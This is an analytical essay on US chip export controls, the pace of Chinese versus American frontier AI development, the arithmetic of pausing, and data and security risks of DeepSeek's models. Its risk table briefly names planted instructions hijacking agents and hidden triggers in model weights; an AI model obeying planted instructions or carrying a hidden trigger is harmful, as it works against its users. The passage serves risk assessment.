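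Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to measure a response to scarce compute, in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving compute, such as "quantization", "low latency" and "GPU-hours". They sorted the papers into six topics and counted the contributions of authors at Chinese and American institutions. For each topic and quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and compared the result with the same difference in the third quarter of 2022, just before the first chip rule. China's relative emphasis grew in compression, inference, efficient fine-tuning and running models on small devices.

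This is suggestive, but Jin and colleagues compared numbers of papers, not shares. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so the difference would probably have widened even for topics unrelated to chips. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, soon after the baseline, also changed what researchers everywhere worked on. The four topics that grew are mostly about adapting and running models, whereas the argument from V3 is about training them cheaply.

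In a second test, Jin and colleagues counted forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy decisions, including the chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to work on. For language-model projects, forks linked to China rose by 0.143 per project per week, and those linked to the US rose by 0.012. The difference is about one fork per project every eight weeks.

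Jin and colleagues assigned forks to a country crudely, by the time of day. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records normally are, most of the European and Indian working day counts as Chinese. DeepSeek also released V3 24 days after the December 2024 rule, inside the five-week window, so some of the rise may reflect interest in V3. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations. The results are consistent with the controls pushing Chinese developers towards open models, but they don't show that the controls made those models more efficient.

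Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute people have needed to invent new methods. He listed 36 methods used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found the papers that introduced them, and estimated how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The experiments in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, needed only eight chips of the time. Developing nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. But some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

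A limit of eight H100s, or of the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the development of new methods in rival countries. The finding is more credible because it goes against his hope that governments can limit AI progress.

However, Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the original papers. He left out failed attempts and later tests of whether a method still works in a large model. He also couldn't include the secret methods of American companies or anything about reinforcement learning. For methods that need a significant amount of compute, the amount required is growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was already bigger than that.

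Barnett's data suggest that controls do little to stop Chinese developers from inventing new methods, but also that chip scarcity isn't what produces inventions. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods Barnett listed for V3, and the others often came from people with no shortage of chips. Barnett thinks even five is probably an overcount, because companies tend to cite their own work.

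Some of the evidence that controls backfire comes from other industries or from chipmaking. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, warn that restrictions can spur the breakthroughs they aim to prevent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents, as we would expect from companies that have to replace a lost supplier. These increases show effort, some of which may go into reinventing what the companies could previously buy.

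### What the controls could affect, and what would show it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "Chinese AI" as one thing. Chip controls could affect the best model a Chinese company can train, how many experiments it can run, how many people it can serve, and how well China can make its own chips.

The effect of chip controls on China's best single model is the hardest to see. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) concluded that the controls had "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models. A final training run takes a few thousand chips, which is few enough to smuggle or rent. Controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out.

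In early 2025, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation replied that the controls needed more time because Chinese chip stockpiles had yet to age. This was a good answer then, but the 2023 rule is now more than three years old and China's lag hasn't clearly grown. The best defence is that the controls were never applied consistently. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026, and the US government was approving chip sales to China that year.

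The new limits on renting chips make 2027 a better test of the controls. If Chinese developers' lag grew from about seven months to ten, that would fit a halving of China's effective compute. American companies' new defences against distillation could also lengthen the lag, but if ByteDance, which reportedly doesn't distil competitors' models, falls further behind too, the loss of chips is the more likely cause. The controls would look ineffective if Chinese developers lost their rented chips and still stayed six or seven months behind or got closer.

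A chip shortage should hurt developers more by limiting how many experiments they can run. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used about half of them for research. If a typical new method comes to need 1,000 H100s, that research share could support 850 such projects at once. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese developers have to share that total, and much of it goes to other uses. Engineers at several Chinese companies say the shortage has already slowed their research.

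If Chinese developers keep publishing new methods at a steady rate, that would suggest the chip controls aren't hurting their research much. Fewer new methods and longer gaps between models would suggest the controls are hurting it, though developers might also publish less because they have become more secretive.

Serving users takes far more chips than training one model, so the controls should have a visible effect there too. DeepSeek had to restrict access for paying developers after R1, long before the shortages of autumn 2026. But in 2025 the media reported that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle. AI Frontiers attributes this partly to badly run data centres owned by state companies. It also suggests, on evidence it admits is weak, that the controls may have encouraged such companies to buy chips for political reasons. If this explanation is right, China was short of good clusters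 as well as chips.

Popular American services also ration access, so rationing by Chinese companies would count in favour of the controls only if they kept turning customers away while American companies with similar growth in demand did not. If Chinese companies served rapidly growing numbers of people cheaply on Huawei's chips, that would count against the controls. Companies in other countries can host the open Chinese models on unrestricted Nvidia chips, so the controls limit the developers' revenue more than the use of their models.

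The case that the controls have worked is strongest for chipmaking, mainly because of the limits on equipment. The US pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and probably become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. This is speculative, but China's actual output is very small. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 B300s in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Feith favours the controls, but this estimate is close to the one in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, which puts Huawei at less than 1%.

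Those who think the controls have backfired can point to China's growing self-reliance. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Domestic chips could reach that share despite Huawei's tiny output because the controls have also shrunk the market, by preventing Chinese companies from buying many more Nvidia chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* predicted that the gap in memory would close quickly and noted Chinese plans to ship a newer generation of HBM by 2026. MiniMax's shortage of HBM suggests that the gap is still open.

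Chinese companies also get around controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2025 Allen's industry sources told him that SMIC had bought American tools from two other Chinese chipmakers, which had obtained them legally by promising to make only less advanced chips. SMIC expected the tools to raise its production of 7-nanometre chips to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Allen calculated that this would be enough for millions of Huawei AI chips a year if SMIC made nothing else. Huawei plans to make far fewer in 2026.

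Huawei's output as a share of American output is the best figure for judging the controls. According to Feith, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expects them to be as much as 17 times as powerful by 2027, which would be a success for the controls. A rise in Huawei's share from 1–2% to 10% within a few years would be a serious failure and make it much harder to argue that tighter rules on Nvidia's sales can keep China behind. DeepSeek's V5, which the company is training mainly on Huawei chips, should give an earlier indication. If it comes out in 2027 and trails the frontier by no more than V4-Pro did, Brookings' argument will be much stronger than it was when DeepSeek was training on H800s.

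## Effect on the pace of frontier development

Cheap Chinese models could speed up American development, because a company has a reason to move faster when a rival is only a few months behind, or slow it down, because companies may have less money to spend on development if a rival gives away a similar model. They also affect the debate over deliberately slowing development, since opponents of a slowdown ask what China would do in the meantime.

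### Earlier releases

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that having a new competitor was invigorating and that "we will pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and made it available to free ChatGPT users. The following week OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning. R1 had shown its own in full from the start.

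Altman had announced in December 2024 that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so R1 probably didn't change the release date much, though it may have influenced who got the model and how much of its reasoning they could see. A company can also release a model earlier without finishing its research any sooner.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Opus 5 overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga mentions speculation that American companies hold finished models in reserve to release in response to competitors, though no public evidence confirms it. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so K3 could at most have affected when Anthropic released Opus 5.

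R1 also added only one company to an already crowded field. Soon after its release, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and competition with OpenAI and Anthropic is enough to explain that pace.

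Anthropic's recent behavior is evidence against strong competitive pressure from China. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models.

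The clearest response to the Chinese models was the release of open-weight models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Taboga also lists Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, although Google had started the Gemma series before R1. Most of these models are small, so they are weak evidence of how fast the frontier moves.

### Borrowed methods

American companies can reuse the training methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, written soon after R1, predicted that this sharing would shorten technology cycles as developers everywhere built on each improvement. It also predicted that small companies would benefit by copying low-cost methods for specialised applications, which would spread AI more widely without advancing the frontier.

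Outsiders can't easily check how much the leading American companies have borrowed, because the companies don't publish how they train their models. Some evidence suggests the gain was modest. Some of DeepSeek's work, such as DualPipe, mainly made up for the H800's slow links. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* accepts that Chinese developers have produced some legendary innovations, especially in efficiency, but argues that American innovations far outnumber them. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek had developed at most five of the 17 methods in V3, which also suggests that most of the useful ideas came from elsewhere.

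A rough calculation gives the scale. If the effective compute of the leading American companies grows 15-fold a year, a borrowed method that makes training 30% more efficient is worth about five weeks of progress:

12 × ln 1.3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.2 months.

A method that doubled efficiency would move frontier development ahead by about three months, but only once. To raise the rate of progress permanently, Chinese developers would have to keep supplying methods that American companies wouldn't soon have found for themselves.

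### Investors, prices and research budgets

Investors reacted strongly to both R1 and K3. Taboga compared closing prices at the start and end of each reaction. The table shows some of the percentage changes.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1 | −5.8 |
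| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1 |

The overall falls after R1 and K3 were almost the same, but the biggest losers were different. Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how many chips AI would need, because DeepSeek's reported costs were so low. K3 came with no such claim. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on it cost $2,437, only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors seem to have seen K3 as another supplier at roughly the existing price, which was worst for companies that sell similar models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models but have other large businesses, and their shares moved by between −1.3% and +3.9%.

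These figures don't measure the effect of either model. Both periods were during an earnings season, and the July one also coincided with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga chose the dates from market commentary and did not separate these influences. He warns that the falls aren't upper bounds either, since good news elsewhere may have hidden part of the reaction.

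The share prices also reflect expected profits, not the speed of research. Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 because investors feared that demand for chips would weaken. Instead, its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. CSIS had predicted this. But reasoning models and agents would have increased demand for chips even without R1, so Nvidia's growth shows only that cheap models didn't reduce total demand.

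Price competition could still slow frontier development by cutting the revenue that pays for research. Some customers have switched to cheaper models. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, the share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026.

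Their use still grew from 0.34 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, because total traffic on the site rose about a hundredfold. Even if their average price had fallen by 90%, their income from OpenRouter would have almost quadrupled. Taboga thinks customers pay for tools, reliable service, data-handling guarantees and a company they can hold liable, as well as for the model. Moving a large set of agents to another provider also takes work.

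The companies' total revenue is better evidence than data from OpenRouter, which handles only a small part of the market. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion a year later. In August 2026, The Business Times reported that it was over $40 billion. That month, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's figure above $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November. American companies might have earned more without cheap rivals, but it's hard to see a shortage of research money in these numbers.

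Low-cost models close to the frontier also give leading companies a reason to develop new models faster. If an open-weight model catches up with a closed one after about seven months, the closed model's developer has roughly that long to charge a premium before it needs a better model. This price pressure may well push leading companies to spend more on research, as long as investors keep paying for it.

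### The trend since 2024

Frontier progress doesn't seem to have sped up after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, as it should have if cheap, close rivals had substantially quickened development. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, found an acceleration in its index of general capability, but dated it to April 2024, nine months before R1. After that date, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the pace stayed about steady while Chinese models spread. The rise of reasoning models is a more plausible explanation for the 2024 acceleration.

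A small effect wouldn't show up in the index, though. If competition led American companies to release every model a month earlier, the whole line would move up by a little over one point, with the same slope. We also can't observe whether progress would have slowed without the Chinese models.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's figures cover little of that period, so they don't contradict him. But he attributes the speedup mainly to the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which would be happening at American companies with or without DeepSeek.

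### China as an argument against slowing down

The argument that the United States should not slow down predates R1. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series about superintelligence, warned in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that China had a clear path to becoming competitive. It argued that a large lead would make development safer, because two rivals in a close race would both abandon caution.

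*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how politicians and companies used this reasoning after R1. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The next month, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to win the race with China, but the ban never became law.

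Amodei's September 2026 essay drew the same reply. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

One answer is that most proposed regulation is too light to affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this case about California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the biggest companies to disclose information about their models and safety practices. This seems right, so concern about losing the race to China should count for much less against disclosure rules than against a pause.

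*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the United States gives up safety for a lead that disappears within months. Its evidence is that the performance gap shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. But percentage gaps between benchmark scores are a poor guide to the size of a lead, and the lag in months has not disappeared. A seven-month lead that the leader keeps renewing has some value, even though each model loses its advantage quickly.

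Qian's better objection is that people judge the lead by things that have little to do with it. Those who say China is winning point to its engineers, electricity, data, cheap open-weight models and fast adoption of AI. But she notes that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Extra electricity doesn't make up for missing chips, and a country can use AI widely without being able to build the best models. Qian thinks these arguments persist because people fear losing a race and accept evidence that confirms the fear.

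The history supports her. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, and the argument against slowing down has stayed much the same. R1 and its successors gave that argument vivid examples, but it should rest on the measured gap, which they didn't change.

### How a small lag limits a pause

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent it on alignment. In an earlier essay, he called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He still accepts that the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves.

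Some simple arithmetic shows how tight the limit is. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops for P months. Normally the follower makes a month's worth of progress every month, but a share s of this depends on the leader, for example because the follower trains on the leader's outputs or copies its methods. While the leader stands still, the follower advances by only (1 − s)P months' worth, so

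new lag = L − (1 − s)P.

With an initial lag of eight months, a pause of 12 months and a share of one half, the follower gains six months and the leader keeps a lead of two months. The table shows the remaining lag for other pauses and shares, with the same initial lag. A negative number means that the follower has moved ahead.

| Length of pause | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
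| 12 months | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| 24 months | −16 | −4 | 2 |

The formula also applies to a slowdown if P stands for the months of progress the leader gives up. A leader that works at half speed for two years gives up 12 months of progress and also ends up two months ahead.

The hardest quantity to estimate is how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already proven, and buy training data and practice tasks after the price has dropped. The best estimate of the benefit comes from the Institute for Progress. It calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which alone should put them 13 months ahead, and estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5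 months. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following is somewhat larger because it includes more than distillation.

This estimate describes how much of the lead Chinese developers recover by following, not how much they would slow down if the leader stopped. The two are the same only if following always recovers half of the remaining lead. In that case, a 12-month pause would cut the compute lead from 13 months to one, and the actual lag from 6.5 months to half a month. If following instead recovered a fixed 6.5 months, Chinese developers would catch up with the paused frontier in 6.5 months. Either way, they would need their own compute to go beyond it, and they couldn't do so until 13 months after the pause began.

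After that, the formula probably understates how far the leader would fall behind. Chinese developers would have nobody left to follow, but their own supply of compute would still be growing. If their progress continued at the normal rate, they would be 11 months ahead after a two-year pause, not the 5.5 that the formula gives. Their progress could be slower if they also rely on American research for new methods.

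Amodei estimates the lead at six to 12 months, so "an extra year or two" looks like the most a pause could provide. With s at one half, a pause would use up a six-month lead in 12 months and a 12-month lead in 24. He could gain that time and keep the lead only if China also slowed down or the lead grew first, and he calls for both.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's own promises. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules on what safeguards it needs before developing more dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its closest competitors, the American companies OpenAI and Google, hardly depend on Claude, so s is close to zero and each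 month of pausing shortens Anthropic's lead by a month. If Anthropic were three months ahead, its six-week delay would halve its lead. A Chinese rival seven months behind would matter only if all the American companies paused together.

The measures under discussion are much smaller than a year's pause. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60–90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5–5 months. He puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, since its other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. These estimates are medians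 from a model with wide uncertainty. With s at one half, a delay of two to five months would shorten the United States' lead by 1–2.5 months, which would be tolerable.

Lifland doesn't think that is enough. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible lead allows.

### Slowing together or widening the lead

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down by itself more safely than most people assume. If companies held finished models back for six extra months to test them, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink. A limit on compute would shrink the lead, but by less than it seems, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If American effective compute grows 15-fold a year, halving it would cause a one-time delay of about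 three months. Release delays don't slow research, though, so they wouldn't give alignment researchers much more time before the next model exists.

An agreement among American companies would remove the pressure they put on each other, but even a perfect one would leave competition from China. Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

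If China paused too, the lag would stay the same however long the pause lasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for international coordination and welcomes the White House's steps towards an AI incident hotline with China. But he rejects stopping altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

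Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown so far. Trump rejected one, and Alberto quotes the Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Amodei gives Chinese officials some reason to think so, since he wants both talks and tighter export controls. He admits that an agreement would also be difficult to verify.

Amodei's case for export controls is that a bigger lead leaves more room to slow down. Soon after R1 came out, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important". In May 2026, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and urged the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. It cited an estimate that Huawei's total computing output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, according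 to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Amodei now supports three bills in Congress, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them too, but thinks the United States already has a larger lead than Amodei allows, especially when the lead is judged by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself.

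The Institute for Progress's estimate suggests that halving China's compute would add about three months to the 13-month lead from compute, so Chinese developers would need about 16 months to pass a paused leader. November's rule on renting chips abroad could have some of this effect. On the same estimate, blocking distillation completely would raise the lag from 6.5 months to 13. But Chinese developers would then no longer depend on distilled data, so a pause would no longer slow them down, and they would still pass a paused leader after 13 months. Distillation defences would therefore widen the gap during a pause but not extend how long the leader could safely pause.

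Qian heard in Washington that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The formula can be used to calculate the lead needed for a particular plan. If s is one half and the government wants to pause for a year and still be three months ahead at the end, it needs a nine-month lead at the start, which is two or three months more than most current estimates of the lag.

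## Data and security risks, by where the model is run

Many governments have restricted their own officials' use of Chinese models. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them. The order treats both kinds of product alike, but the risks depend on whose computers run the model. A question typed into DeepSeek's app goes to a server in China. If an American cloud company runs the same model, or the customer downloads it, the question need not reach DeepSeek, but any flaws in the model's weights are still present.

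People can use an open-weight model through the developer's app or API, through another company that hosts the weights, or on their own machines. The table shows the risks in each case.

| Risk | Developer's own app or API | Third-party host | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer receives the user's text | Yes | Only if the host forwards it | No |
| Chinese authorities can demand the text | Yes | Only if the host is under Chinese law or forwards the text | No, for users outside China |
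| Outsiders steal saved text | From the developer | From the host | From the user |
| The operator swaps the model or its filters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planted instructions hijack an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals misuse the model | The developer can filter requests and ban accounts | The host can filter requests and ban accounts | Nobody supervises the user |
| The weights contain a hidden trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible |

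### What DeepSeek collects, and who can demand it

DeepSeek's privacy policy of February 2026 lets the company collect prompts, chat history, uploaded files, photos, voice recordings, account details and technical data about a user's device and network, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek just got banned from federal agencies*. The version in force when R1 came out also listed the rhythm of a user's keystrokes. Most of this is ordinary, since other AI companies keep conversations too, but DeepSeek differs in processing and keeping the data in China.

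China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Officials are supposed to get internal approval first, but a company cannot fight a demand in an independent court, and a foreign user would probably never hear of it. American agencies can also force companies to hand over data, sometimes in secret, though companies can and do challenge these demands in court. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns in the DHS order could also apply to American models.

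There is no public evidence that Chinese agencies have read foreigners' conversations with DeepSeek. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that the company was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but offered no proof. The agencies' legal power to demand the data is enough to worry a government, which can't find out whether they have used it, but someone asking for a recipe has much less to lose.

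South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had also sent what users typed to a cloud company owned by ByteDance, without users' consent. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the service and had stopped on 10 April. Anthropic has alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, which would mean that some data also went to an American company.

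Careless security is better documented than spying. On 29 January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security firm, reported finding a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed the database within about an hour of hearing from Wiz, but Wiz had found it within minutes of starting to look, and its researchers thought others probably had too.

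A week later NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data without encryption and encrypted other data with an outdated method whose key was written into the app. These flaws suggest that the company grew faster than its security team, and they could expose users to criminals as well as governments.

### What regulators found

European and Korean regulators have acted mainly on privacy law. Their orders apply to DeepSeek's own service, not to the weights.

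Italy acted first, in late January 2025, when its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters list of countries' measures from January 2026, does not mention any withdrawal of that order. Italy's competition authority separately investigated whether DeepSeek failed to warn users that its answers could be false, and closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments.

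In South Korea, DeepSeek acknowledged in February 2025 that it had neglected some data protection rules, and agreed to suspend new downloads. India Today's *South Korea orders DeepSeek to suspend chatbot downloads over data privacy violations* reports that existing users could keep using the app. Downloads resumed at the end of April, so the regulator, which had a specific list of faults, got changes within about ten weeks.

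The German case centered on Chinese law, which DeepSeek can't change. European rules let a company send personal data abroad only if it gets protection equivalent to the EU's. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, concluded that DeepSeek had not shown this, partly because Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access and users can't enforce their own rights there. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to comply, stop the transfers or withdraw the app. It didn't answer, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google. The Tom's Guide headline *DeepSeek faces yet another country-wide ban* overstates this, since Kamp only asked the two companies to consider blocking the app. Her argument has a precedent in a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, which struck down an agreement on sending data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

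### Bans on government devices

Governments don't need to prove a privacy violation before they restrict their own staff. Many acted within weeks of R1's release.

| Government | Who may not use DeepSeek | Since | Latest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Staff using government devices | February 2025 | Listed in January 2026 |
| Taiwan | Government departments | February 2025 | Listed in October 2026 |
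| South Korea | Foreign, trade and defence ministries, on work computers | February 2025 | Described as a temporary block in the case of the trade ministry |
| Czech Republic | Public administration | July 2025 | Listed in October 2026 |
| Netherlands | Civil servants | Announced by July 2025 | Listed in October 2026 |
| United States | Federal civilian agencies | July 2026 | In force, with a review every year |

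Belgium and Canada also restrict officials' use of DeepSeek, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026). India's finance ministry asked its employees to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT, because any outside chatbot could expose confidential documents.

US authorities at first restricted DeepSeek separately. The Pentagon's network agency started blocking it on 28 January 2025, and NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department, Texas and Virginia among the others that barred it from government devices. The DHS order replaced these separate bans for civilian agencies. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, but it did not become public until 19 October. Agencies had 60 days from signing to request an exception, so the deadline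 had passed before contractors could read the order.

The DHS order doesn't cover national security and intelligence systems. The Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private citizens and businesses can still use DeepSeek, unless they work for the government. Many civilian contractors must now check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work and report any use they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

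### Why running the weights elsewhere removes the data risk

To answer a prompt, a program turns it into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a fixed sequence and converts the result back into text, none of which requires a network connection. A copy of V4-Pro therefore works just as well on a server with no internet access. DeepSeek can't see what anyone asks that copy, so it has no prompts to hand over under Chinese law.

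The program that runs the model could in principle send data out, but users can choose software that DeepSeek didn't write and whose code anyone can read. The file format is a greater risk. Some older model files can run hidden commands when opened, and in 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face. DeepSeek publishes its weights in a newer format that holds only numbers and their labels. Some open models also come with a little loading code, which a cautious user can read or replace.

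Small models are practical to run locally. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end graphics card. The largest models need a rack of expensive chips. An organisation that runs one also has to do work that a provider would otherwise do, which eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists as access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing. A company that does this badly may leak more data than if it had paid a competent American host.

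When a third party hosts the model, the customer's text goes to that host, so the host's security and its country's laws matter instead of DeepSeek's. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their clouds within days of its release. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* names Snowflake, Vercel and OpenRouter as American companies that use DeepSeek's models in their services. OpenRouter needs more care than an ordinary host because it passes requests on to other providers, which can include DeepSeek itself unless the customer excludes it.

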